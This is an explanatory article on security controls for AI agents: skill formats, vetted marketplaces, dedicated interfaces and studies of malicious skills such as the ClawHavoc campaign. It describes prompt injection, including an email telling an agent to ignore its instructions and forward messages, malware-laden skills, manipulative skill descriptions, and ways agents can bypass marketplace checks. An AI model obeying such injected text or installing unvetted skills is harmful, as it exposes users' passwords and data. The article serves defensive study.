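# Vetted skill marketplaces and model-specific interfaces as security controls for AI agents

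## How an AI agent gains abilities and acts on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software lets the model take an action on a computer, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and edit programs. Similar products sort files, answer email and fill in forms for office workers. An agent comes with general tools, and its users extend it by installing packages, often written by strangers. A common kind of package is the skill, a folder that contains written instructions for a particular task and sometimes small programs.

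A skill can direct almost anything the agent can do on its user's machine, so a bad one can do a lot of damage. Two proposals aim to limit that damage. One would let agents install skills only from marketplaces that review what they list. The other would give models their own interfaces, with a defined set of operations, instead of the screens and command lines that people use.

### One task from request to result

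When someone types "file this month's invoices", the request goes first to the harness, the software around the model. The harness loads skills, offers tools, runs the model's actions and applies the user's permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's harness runs, and other agents work in broadly the same way.

The harness first builds a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. The prompt contains standing instructions, a definition of each tool, the user's request and a note on the current folder. The definition of the tool for running commands, for example, gives its name, a one-line description and its inputs, which are the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model responds with text that is either a final answer to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.

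For the invoices, the first call might list the files in the Downloads folder. The harness checks the call against the user's settings, runs it, adds the list to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the names of fourteen PDF files, and the model outputs a call to read one. The prompt grows with every round until the model writes a message without a tool call, perhaps to report that it filed thirteen invoices and found no date on the last. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin.

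Nobody writes these steps out beforehand. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, so it asks the user whether to fetch the company's expense policy and continues once the user agrees. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment, meaning the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach. A well-trained model can still do harm because of a careless setting in any of the other three.

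The model only produces text. Every effect on the computer comes from the harness or a program the harness starts, which makes it possible to control an agent from outside the model.

### Inside a skill

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Willison (2025), a software developer who read the standard on its release, enjoyed how small it was but called it "quite heavily under-specified".

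A skill for the invoice task might consist of a folder named `invoice-filing` with a script in it and this SKILL.md file:

```
---
name: invoice-filing
description: Renames PDF invoices and files them by month. Use when the user asks to file or sort invoices.
allowed-tools: Read
---
Read each PDF in the folder that the user names.
Run scripts/extract.py to get the supplier, date and total.
Rename the file and move it to the folder for its month.
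If the date is missing, ask the user.
```

The lines between the dashes are the header. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only two header fields, a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow the header in ordinary language, and the standard does not restrict their format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

An agent loads all this in three stages, chiefly to save space in the prompt:

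1. When the agent starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads the full instruction text. The standard recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens.
3. Scripts and other files come in only when the instructions call for them.

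At the second stage, the model judges which skills match using only descriptions written by the skills' authors, so an author who wants a skill to load often can write its description accordingly. At the third stage, when the agent runs `extract.py`, the model receives what the script prints but not its source, as Li, Wu and colleagues point out. The agent could read the file first, but the format doesn't require it to. Someone who reads only SKILL.md before installing a skill has therefore read only part of what will run.

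Individual products add to the format. In Claude Code, a skill's text may contain commands, which the harness runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. Anthropic describes this as a way to give the model current data, such as the latest changes to a project. It also means a skill can run a program without the model choosing to run it.

### What allowed-tools does

The third header line in the example, the optional `allowed-tools` field, names tools that the skill's author wants the harness to approve in advance. In Claude Code, the agent can use those tools without asking the user, until the user sends the next message. The field does not make the invoice skill read-only, because every other tool remains available under the usual settings. The agent can still ask to run the skill's script, and the script can do whatever the user's account allows. Anthropic warns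 that a skill can grant itself broad access through this field and advises users to check it in any skill that arrives with someone else's project.

Claude Code also has a `disallowed-tools` field, which removes tools while the skill is active. The skill's author also writes this field, so it protects against honest mistakes but not against a dishonest author. These declarations also don't carry over reliably between products. The standard labels `allowed-tools` experimental, and Li, Wu and colleagues found that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

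Skill developers often leave the field that lists a skill's tools empty or incomplete. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from two skill marketplaces. Of the 6,061 whose headers the study's software could parse, 770, about one in eight, declared any tools, and 59% of those 770 understated what the files in the skill's folder could do. The 59% is an estimate, because a language model judged what each folder could do by reading it, and the sample deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. Whatever the exact figure, the main reason for the gap is that a skill loses nothing by leaving a tool off its list, whereas a phone app cannot use a permission it fails to request. The field also has no way to express some of the things that matter most, such as access to passwords and keys.

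### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

A plugin is a larger package that may contain skills along with other parts. In Claude Code, Anthropic explains, a skill folder becomes a plugin when its author adds a small description file, and it can then bring further agents, hooks and tool connections with it. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, for instance at startup. Installing a plugin can thus add programs that run whether or not the model ever loads one of its skills. (The ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 and 2024 were something else: connections to services that ran entirely on their providers' computers.)

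The tool connections usually follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A skill gives the model text to follow, while an MCP server is a running program that gives it operations to call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather server with a tool named `get_weather`, which has a one-sentence description and one required input, a location as text. The harness gets the list of tools from the server and shows it to the model. If the model calls `get_weather` with "New York", the harness passes the call to the server and returns the temperature and conditions to the model.

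The server may run on the user's own machine or on a remote one. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The application that contains the agent, called the host, keeps the full conversation and is responsible for enforcing consent and security rules. MCP's maintainers acknowledge that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leave it to each product's developers to provide that option.

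A person's ability to refuse an agent's requests is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw. That rate alone proves little, since most requests are presumably harmless, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

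### Three ways of acting on a computer

An agent can work through a graphical interface, a command line or a programming interface. Here is one small step of the invoice task, moving a file into the folder for November, done each way:

| Way of acting | What the model works from | What the model sends |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical interface | A screenshot, or a list of the buttons and fields on the screen | A drag from the file's position to the folder's, then a request for a new screenshot to see whether it worked |
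| Command line | The text output of earlier commands | `mv scan-014.pdf Invoices/2026-11/` |
| Programming interface | The definition of an operation and its inputs | A call to `file_invoice` with the inputs `scan-014.pdf` and `2026-11` |

Mouse and keyboard control, the command line and programming interfaces all reach the harness as tool calls, but they differ in how much a single tool covers. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs. Mouse and keyboard control works with almost any program, including old ones that have no other interface, but every click requires another round through the model. The command line gives quick access to many existing utilities, which also makes it dangerous, because the tool that moves an invoice can also erase the disk. A programming interface behaves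 predictably and does only what someone has built it to do, so an agent with no other interface cannot complete a task that needs an operation nobody foresaw.

The choice also affects what the harness must do to enforce a security rule. For example, to apply the rule "invoices may go only into the Invoices folder" to a drag across the screen, the harness must work out what was at the start and end points. To apply it to a command, the harness must interpret a small piece of program text. The call to `file_invoice` has no input for any other folder, so the rule is already part of the operation. A dedicated interface is a set of operations designed in this way for a model to call, and MCP is one way to offer it.

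### Prompt injection and ambient authority

Everything the model reads, including its standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the invoices, arrives in one prompt. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Anthropic gives the example of an agent searching an inbox where one email tells it to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply. An invoice could contain a similar instruction. Attacking through a malicious skill is easier because the model is supposed to follow a skill's text, so the attacker does not need to disguise an instruction as data.

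How much harm follows depends on what the agent can do, and by default it can do whatever its user can. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for power that a program has because of whose account it runs under, whether or not the task needs it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* credits the term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble. The standard example, from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is older than the term. Around 1974, a computing company called Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates other programs, write to a system folder so that it could store usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the billing file because it had permission to change it, even though the user did not.

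An agent with a skill is in the same position as the compiler. Pandey and colleagues point out that installing a skill gives the agent no new privileges, but lets the skill's author direct the privileges it already has. The invoice skill needs only one folder, but the session that runs it may also have access to the user's email, saved passwords and the company's servers.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

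*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, under which a program or person should have only the powers the job requires. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, applies this principle to folders. Users can open a folder to the agent for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. The last setting prevents an agent that misreads an invoice, or follows instructions written in one, from deleting the originals.

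Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every protected thing, whatever route the access takes. It is easy to get wrong. For example, a developer who builds on the Agent SDK can list the permitted skills, and the tool that loads skills will not load any others. But Anthropic notes that the other skills' files stay on the disk, where the agent can still reach them with its tools for reading files and running commands.

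Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found the same pattern when they tested three popular command-line agents. The checks sat in individual tools, so when one tool refused a change, an agent could make it by another route. According to Bolin, Codex had a similar gap in January 2026 because the restricted area in which it ran commands did not cover tools from MCP servers, which had to supply their own safeguards. Rules that exist only in the prompt are weaker still. Li, Huang and colleagues found that such rules met none of the classic requirements for an access check: that nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and someone can verify that it works.

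### Where the two proposals act

A control point is a place that a class of installations or actions must pass through, and where a rule can allow, change or refuse them. SC Media's *AI control points* uses the term more loosely, for any area where an organization can apply or verify a requirement, including monitoring. The stricter sense is more useful for judging security claims, because a tester can check whether any installation or action in the class can bypass the control point.

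A vetted marketplace controls which skills reach the agent. Its reviewers examine a skill before anyone has given the agent a task and can refuse to list it, but they cannot see the invoices that the skill will later read. Anthropic points out that even a tool connection that has passed every check for malicious code can still bring a document with hostile instructions into the prompt. A dedicated interface controls what the agent can do. It applies the same limits to each tool call as it is made, whether the call was prompted by the user, a bad skill or a line in a PDF. However, it cannot detect where the call originated, and it will allow a harmful request that fits the permitted operations.

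A skill marketplace or a model-specific interface works as a control only if there is no way around it. Copying a folder to the place where the agent looks for skills is enough to install a skill, and Claude Code detects new folders there even during a session. A marketplace therefore controls installation only if the harness refuses skills from anywhere else. An organization's administrators can impose this restriction in Claude Code. Similarly, a carefully designed `file_invoice` operation controls little if the agent also has unrestricted access to a command line.

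Training the model to behave well is a separate kind of protection, which makes harmful actions less likely but not impossible. It has become quite effective. Anthropic reports that in a public test of resistance to prompt injection, single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. The rate rose to 5 or 6% when attackers could adapt and try up to 100 times. With such a model, a vetted marketplace or model-specific interface is less urgent for a user whom nobody is targeting, but a patient attacker still has a meaningful chance of succeeding.

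Reviewing records of an agent's actions can help to trace and repair a failure, but by then files may already have been sent out. The records may also show nothing unusual. Anthropic observes that when hostile text causes an agent to send data out through a tool it has permission to use, the log shows a successful, authorized call.

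## What a vetted marketplace is, and the argument for one

Vetting is any check of a skill or its publisher that can stop or restrict a listing. Services that call themselves marketplaces vary widely in how much they vet, and some don't vet at all. In Claude Code, a marketplace is just a catalog of plugins. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains how any team can make one from a git repository or from folders on a local disk. How much protection a catalog gives depends on who holds the files, who checks them and when.

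### Five kinds of marketplace

| Arrangement | Who holds the files | Who checks them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The author, usually on a public code host | Nobody but the user | Whenever the user bothers to |
| Index of outside repositories | The author; the index holds only addresses | Scanning software, if anyone | After the author has published the skill |
| Publication with automatic scanning | The marketplace | Scanning software, with staff to handle reports and appeals | Around the time of upload |
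| Reviewed catalog | The operator, except for tools on the developer's own server | Scanning software and usually the operator's staff | Before listing, and again for new versions |
| An organization's private catalog | The organization or its supplier | Administrators, often with a supplier's scanner | When a member uploads or edits a skill |

DeepSeek Harness, an agent that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in August 2026, has relied on open publication. DeepSeek's product page links to a GitHub topic for community plugins. Anyone can list a plugin there by adding the topic's label to their repository on GitHub, the public code host.

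skills.sh, which the web-hosting company Vercel operates, is an index. It covers every public skill that people install with its command-line tool and ranks them by number of installations. According to Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*, the first installation of a new skill triggers an automatic review, and a change to the skill's contents triggers another. Installation comes first and review second, which is the reverse of what most people would expect from a shop.

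Since early 2026, three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, have also audited skills on the site. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, when they flag a skill as malicious, the site hides it from rankings and search results, but people can still go directly to its page, which shows a warning. skills.sh does not guarantee the quality or security of anything it lists.

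An index can also go out of date, because the files stay in their authors' repositories. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected skills from three marketplaces in spring 2026 for *Context Matters* and found that 21,800 of the indexed skills were no longer in the repositories.

### ClawHub: open to all, with scanning

ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its users' own computers. Anyone can publish skills there, and ClawHub stores the files itself. Under the rules OpenClaw announced in February 2026, skills were scanned after they were published. ClawHub approved skills rated benign, left suspicious ones up with a warning, and blocked downloads of those rated malicious.

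The rules had become more elaborate by 25 November 2026. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes audits that combine two scanners, SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G, with a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system. Each release receives a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, or Pending while the audits run. It also receives a risk level, which measures how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended. A skill that posts to a user's account might get a Review status and a medium risk level even if nobody suspects its author of wrongdoing.

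The main test is coherence, meaning whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents match what a user would reasonably expect. A skill that needs a password can pass if it says so and the need fits its purpose. This standard is sensible for tools that are useful because they are powerful, but it tests for honest disclosure more than careful design, so a skill that passes may still handle the password badly.

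ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files because A.I.G cannot yet scan them. A Pass means the audits found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw tells users that a Pass is not a guarantee.

ClawHub relies partly on its users to monitor published listings. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, also as of 25 November 2026, invites them to report malicious or misleading listings, which moderators can hide. ClawHub also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers. A publisher who gets an automatic warning and does not improve by the deadline can lose their account without a person making the decision.

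### Catalogs with reviewers

OpenAI reviews plugins before listing them in the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, as of 15 November 2026, a publisher must first prove their identity as a person or a business. The publisher then uploads a package, and automated checks examine its description and skills. Any required skill scan must finish successfully before the publisher can submit the plugin for review.

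A plugin that connects to an MCP server is tested more practically. The publisher supplies a test account, a video, five cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should decline or do nothing. A plugin that consists only of skills needs no test cases, which is a little odd from a security standpoint, since a skill's instructions can direct the agent's use of every tool it has.

Once the plugin is public, OpenAI scans its server every day. If the scan flags a change to a tool, users keep the definition OpenAI approved earlier, and a new tool stays unavailable until it passes. A change to a skill requires a new package, with its own checks.

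Anthropic has several levels of review, and its directory policy, as of 6 August 2026, covers MCP servers, skills and plugins. Anthropic requires descriptions to match precisely what the software does. It forbids hidden or encoded instructions, as well as software that directs Claude to fetch behavioral instructions from outside sources. A reviewer could not have read those outside instructions, and their author could rewrite them at any time.

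In June 2026, Anthropic said that plugins receive a basic automated review and that those with an "Anthropic Verified" badge receive a further review of quality and safety. In July, it said that it decides at its own discretion what to include in its official Claude Code marketplace, while a separate community marketplace takes plugins submitted through forms.

As of 22 November 2026, connectors, which are MCP servers that users link to Claude, had three labels. A Custom connector is one that the user added and Anthropic never reviewed. A Community connector has passed a screening. Reviewers have tried each tool in a Verified connector, but Anthropic states that the label "isn't a security audit". Developers cannot apply for the Verified label. Anthropic picks candidates by how useful it thinks they are to Claude's users, so a connector may lack the label because it is unpopular rather than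 unsafe.

"Verified" has another meaning at NVIDIA, the chip company, which publishes a catalog of skills for its own software. As of 7 November 2026, NVIDIA used the word for a skill that it had cataloged, scanned with SkillSpector, signed and documented on a "skill card", which lists the skill's owner, license, dependencies and known risks. Tests of how well the skill performs its task were still to come. OpenAI verifies the developer's identity. The word therefore refers to working tools in the first case, to origin and paperwork at NVIDIA, and to a person or company at OpenAI. A user who sees it in all three places might wrongly assume a common standard.

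Chainguard, a company that sells hardened versions of open-source software, goes further and edits the skills. It takes popular skills from community registries, checks them against its own rules, and has an automated agent fix one problem at a time, for example by narrowing a skill's access to the command line. Users can see every change and the reason for it. When the original skill or the rules change, the system rechecks the skill. The service was in beta on 9 October 2026. It is only loosely a reviewed catalog, since software does most of the reviewing.

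### Private catalogs, and DeepSeek's planned store

An organization can run a catalog for its own members, and Anthropic provides a scanner for this, described in its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scanner is a feature of Claude's Enterprise plans and is on by default for organizations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. When a member uploads or edits a third-party skill, Claude examines it, usually within two minutes, and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. After a warning, the member can use the skill once they acknowledge the warning. A fail blocks the skill unless an owner, or someone else with permission to manage the organization's libraries, allows that version.

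The scanner skips skills that the organization already had, skills that members create with Claude, and skills that arrive through an MCP server. It also does not run for organizations that use zero data retention or Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so it is unavailable to some of the customers with the most sensitive data.

DeepSeek is planning an official marketplace for Harness. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026), developers will distribute plugins through it, and DeepSeek will improve plugin security at the same time. The company has published little about review. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy*, as of 13 August 2026, advises people to install only plugins and skills that "come from trusted sources and have been reviewed", but does not specify who should review them or how. The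 plan described in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *DeepSeek Harness日活达154万，第三方插件增至3.5万个* (2026) includes better security mechanisms but no review procedure. Until DeepSeek publishes one, the planned store could be any of the first four kinds.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for a vetted marketplace is that reviewers can check a skill once for everyone who installs it. To install an invoice skill safely on their own, users would have to read its instructions, its scripts and whatever the scripts download, and do so again after each update, which few will do. Reviewers also have better tools and some knowledge of earlier attacks, and they can withdraw a skill if they find they were wrong to approve it. Phone makers defend their app stores in much the same way.

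For this to make agents safer, four things have to be true:

1. Most skills reach agents through the marketplace.
2. Review can tell harmful skills from harmless ones.
3. The version that the reviewers approved is the version that runs.
4. Users and agents do not install skills from elsewhere.

Shortfalls in the first three premises compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of malicious installations would come through the marketplace, that reviewers saw the installed files in 95% of those cases, and that they catch 90% of the malicious files they see. The marketplace then stops 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 68%, of malicious installations, which leaves almost a third even though the figure at each step is quite good.

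The fourth premise is needed because attackers adapt. If reviewers reject an attacker's skill, the attacker can send victims a repository address instead. If the harness accepts that address, the 80% in the example falls, and better review won't raise it. The fourth premise concerns what an attacker can get people or agents to do, whereas the first concerns what people usually do and matters most for protection against careless authors and opportunists.

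The second premise depends on how accurate scanners and reviewers are, and the third depends on whether the harness records and checks the approved version. The first and fourth depend on how skills reach agents in practice.

### How many skills come through a marketplace

Holzbauer and colleagues provide the best numbers on the first premise. They gathered skills from three marketplaces (ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory) and from public GitHub repositories. After they removed exact duplicates, 238,180 skills remained, of which 91,583, or 38%, had appeared only in the GitHub search.

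That share could be too high or too low. Holzbauer and colleagues left out one collection of 13,304 skills that SkillsDirectory listed, and some of those may have ended up in the GitHub-only group. But they also credited skills.sh with 77,456 additional skill folders from repositories it links to, whether or not it listed each folder. Counting only listed skills would probably raise the share outside the marketplaces well above 38%.

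These are counts of the skills that exist, but the premise is about the skills people install. If most users want the same few hundred popular skills, nearly all installations could go through marketplaces even with tens of thousands of unlisted skills on GitHub. The skills.sh rankings can't show whether this is the case, because they include only installations made with the site's own tool by users who agreed to share the data.

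Default settings probably matter a great deal. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's official marketplace was available in Claude Code from the first interactive session, while any other marketplace took an extra step to add. Many people will never take that step. Harness shows what can happen without such a default. It had about 35,000 third-party plugins by 4 November 2026, and TechNode reports that roughly 60% of active users had created or installed at least one, all before the official marketplace existed. (The figure does not separate those who wrote their own plugin from those who installed a stranger's.)

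Some skills have no reason to pass through a marketplace. People write skills for their own use, often with the agent's help, and teams keep skills in the project's repository so that new colleagues get them with the code. Most of these are harmless, but skills in a stranger's project arrive the same way. The first premise is therefore plausible for an ordinary user of a product with a good default marketplace, but much weaker for programmers, who copy other people's projects every day.

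### Installing from somewhere else

The fourth premise fails for most individual users because vendors design their products to accept skills and plugins from anywhere. The Claude Code command for adding a marketplace accepts a git repository on GitHub or any other host, a folder on the user's disk, or the web address of a catalog file. Since anyone can create a marketplace by writing a single catalog file, a rule to "install only from marketplaces" doesn't restrict users unless it specifies which ones.

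Claude Code does not always ask for confirmation before it accepts a new source. If a user names an unfamiliar marketplace during a session, the software shows the source, asks the user to confirm it, and then opens a page of details about the plugin. The equivalent command on the command line "adds the marketplace without a confirmation step," Anthropic notes, and then installs the plugin. This is convenient for setup scripts, but an agent with command-line access could run the same command, and the user's permission settings would then be the only remaining check.

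Other products are similarly open. A developer who doesn't want to list a connector in Anthropic's directory can give people its address, and they can add it as a Custom connector, which uses the same technology as a listed one. An experimental Harness feature lets users add third-party plugin indexes and install from them, according to 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026), a Chinese guide to Harness plugins. 凤凰网 reports that third-party plugins can also replace Harness's built-in functions. Unless DeepSeek makes an exception, they might be able to replace whatever component enforces the future marketplace's rules.

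Strict listing rules can send people outside the marketplace. OpenAI keeps plugins that contain hooks, which can run programs without the model's involvement, out of its public directory. This is a reasonable precaution, but OpenAI advises developers whose plugins depend on hooks to distribute them for manual installation in the Codex desktop app. Users must therefore get these plugins without OpenAI's review.

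Agents can go around a marketplace as well. Some registries offer search and installation as tools that an agent can call, so it can choose a skill without any person being involved. Holzbauer and colleagues suggest that agents might also come across skills on Moltbook, a discussion site for bots. A marketplace can also list a skill whose purpose is to install others. One such skill on skills.sh, called skill-discovery, contains a script that searches a different plugin site and another that installs what the agent selects. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *skill-discovery* (2026), an audit from 17 February, rated it safe. The auditors checked, among other things, that the installer handles skill names safely and contains no passwords. Those findings may be true, but an audit of the installer can't cover the skills it will fetch later.

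An organization can block unvetted skills much more effectively than an individual can. Claude Code applies the organization's policy to new marketplaces even when the command skips the confirmation step, so administrators can close that route by permitting only certain sources. They must also address skills that someone copies in as a folder and those that come through an MCP server, which Anthropic's scanner does not examine. A company that closes all these routes can make the fourth premise true. For a person with a default installation, a vetted marketplace is a convenient place to find better skills, but only the person's own caution keeps out skills from elsewhere.

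### When the customer is a model

A person browsing a marketplace can weigh a skill's description against other evidence, such as the publisher's name, the number of downloads, or a checkmark that the site adds and the publisher cannot fake. A model mostly gets text, so if a publisher writes "officially verified" in a skill's description, those words appear in the same prompt as any real verification. Unless the harness marks the difference, the model has no sure way to tell the two apart. The model also usually has no record of earlier bad purchases from the same publisher.

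Persuasive wording affects which skills models choose. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, a study of how agents find and choose skills, found that four models picked skills with manipulative descriptions over equivalent originals about 78% of the time on average.

Marketplace operators have started to write rules against this. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, as of 23 October 2026, prohibit any text that manipulates how the model selects or uses other plugins, and rule out tool names such as "best" and "official". Anthropic similarly bans interfering with Claude's use of other software. Reviewers will find it hard to decide when useful guidance becomes salesmanship, because legitimate descriptions are also meant to influence the model. The invoice skill's description, "Use when the user asks to file or sort invoices", does this, and Anthropic requires descriptions to state when Claude should use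 the software. The rules also cover only what the companies list, so an author can write any description for a skill offered from a repository address.

Better information about a skill helps the model only if it comes from someone other than the seller. NVIDIA proposes that an agent load the skill card together with the skill, so that nobody has to audit each installation by hand. This can work if the harness first checks NVIDIA's signature on the files. Without that check, the card is no more trustworthy than the skill author's own description.

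A simpler protection is to let the model choose only among skills that a user or administrator has already approved, and to make installation a separate permission that the model cannot grant itself. A flattering description might still lead the model to pick the worse of two approved skills, but it could not get a new one installed.

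## What scanners find in skill marketplaces, and how far to trust them

A vetted marketplace makes agents safer only if its reviewers can tell harmful skills from harmless ones. Marketplaces offer tens of thousands of skills, so scanning software does most of this checking. Estimates of the share of bad skills in 2026 studies and scanner reports range from under 0.2% to almost half, largely because definitions of "bad" differ.

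### Malicious, vulnerable and powerful skills

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious skill named google-workspace. Its instructions list a "prerequisite", a program that the agent must download from an outside address and run before it starts work. The program is malware, and the office skill is a cover for it.

A vulnerable skill has an honest author but contains a flaw that somebody else could exploit. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenClaw and NVIDIA staff, gives the example of a skill that controls Roku television devices. A known OpenClaw maintainer published it and it works as described, but it also accepts commands through the messaging service Telegram, without clear access control or proper disclosure to the user.

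A powerful skill may have neither problem. Koc and colleagues also describe a skill that uses a desktop app's login session to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. The skill's description discloses this. ClawHub rated the skill clean, while NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills. Both judgments are reasonable, because the score measures how much access the user gives the skill.

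Some skills are hard to classify. One ClawHub skill helps agents browse the web and openly advertises getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub labeled it malicious, although it may do what the person installing it wants and harm only the websites it visits. Offensive tools made up about a third of the listings in which Pandey and colleagues found any sign of a threat. A marketplace can reasonably refuse such tools, but counting them as malicious overstates how many skills attack their own users.

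### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026, and on 1 February it disclosed a coordinated campaign that became known as ClawHavoc. Koi had examined 2,857 skills and judged 341 of them malicious. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Instructions to Exploits* that the count later passed 824 as the registry grew beyond 10,700 skills. Antiy CERT, the incident-response team of a Chinese security company, extended the analysis. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February it had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

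The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings so the copies appeared above the originals. Some skills tricked the user or the agent into running an installer. The malware then searched Windows and Mac computers for saved browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, keys to AI services and the keys programmers use to log in to servers.

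The attackers needed very little to do all this. ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, and it didn't check who was behind an account. Li and colleagues point out that the twelve accounts therefore looked like those of any other newcomers. Users had little information except popularity, which the attackers had faked.

ClawHub responded in February with its rules on automatic scanning and blocked downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues found that by spring it was using both VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, and its own scanner built on a language model.

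The cleanup was eventually thorough, but some of it came late. Zhao and colleagues confirmed 627 malicious skills in a snapshot of ClawHub from 20 April, more than two months after Koi's disclosure. Two publishers accounted for 88% of them. When the researchers checked again on 15 July, those two publishers' malicious skills were all gone. Only 23 of the 627 remained, and ClawHub had labeled 19 of them malicious and four suspicious.

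### Why published rates differ so widely

Reports on ClawHavoc alone give three different rates of malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi's first count works out at 12% of the skills it examined, and the later count at just under 8% of the registry. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that in March the networking company Cisco wrote of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. The last two counts of malicious skills are nearly the same, so most of the gap between their rates must come from different figures for how many skills ClawHub held.

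Studies that cover whole marketplaces differ even more. Liu and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to search 31,132 skills for signs of vulnerability, and found at least one in 26.1% of them. In a second study, they collected 98,380 skills, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious in isolated containers containing fake passwords, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. It found security issues in 1,467, critical issues in 534, and confirmed malicious payloads in 76.

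| Source | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces' own scanners, collected by Holzbauer and colleagues | Three marketplaces | Any flag | 46.8% (ClawHub), 23% (skills.sh), 6% (SkillsDirectory) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | ClawHub's verdict "suspicious" | 37.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security issue | 36.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Any sign of vulnerability | 26.1% |
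| Snyk | 3,984 | A critical issue | 13.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | A suspicious or malicious verdict from a model | 5.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | A confirmed malicious payload | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | Malice that people confirmed after a scan and a test run | 0.95% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | ClawHub's verdict "malicious" | 0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malice confirmed in a test run | 0.16% |

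The rate mostly falls as the standard of proof rises. A skill can be counted in the upper rows just for having a password left in a script. The rates for confirmed malicious skills are lower, from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 630. These rates are probably too low. Liu and colleagues ran only the 4% of skills that had already looked suspicious, so a malicious skill that seemed harmless on a first reading was never tested. ClawHub's 0.3% covers only the skills it still listed on 31 May, after months of removals.

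A few publishers can also change the rate substantially. Without the two largest, the share that Zhao and colleagues confirmed would fall from 0.95% to about 0.1%. A count of skills also doesn't reflect how many people install each one. Li and colleagues report that a malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026, but it would count once in a survey of the marketplace, the same as a malicious skill that nobody installed.

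Even results from the same scanner may not be comparable across studies. VirusTotal failed 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned in the spring data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected, but flagged 8% in the 31 May data that Koc and colleagues analyzed. The registry had changed in between, and the studies may also have counted different results as flags.

### Flagged skills in context

Many of the flags are false alarms, and Holzbauer and colleagues tried to find out how many. Scanners usually check a skill alone, but most skills on GitHub are part of a larger project that can explain what they do. For example, a skill that deletes servers looks alarming by itself but makes sense in a tool for managing servers.

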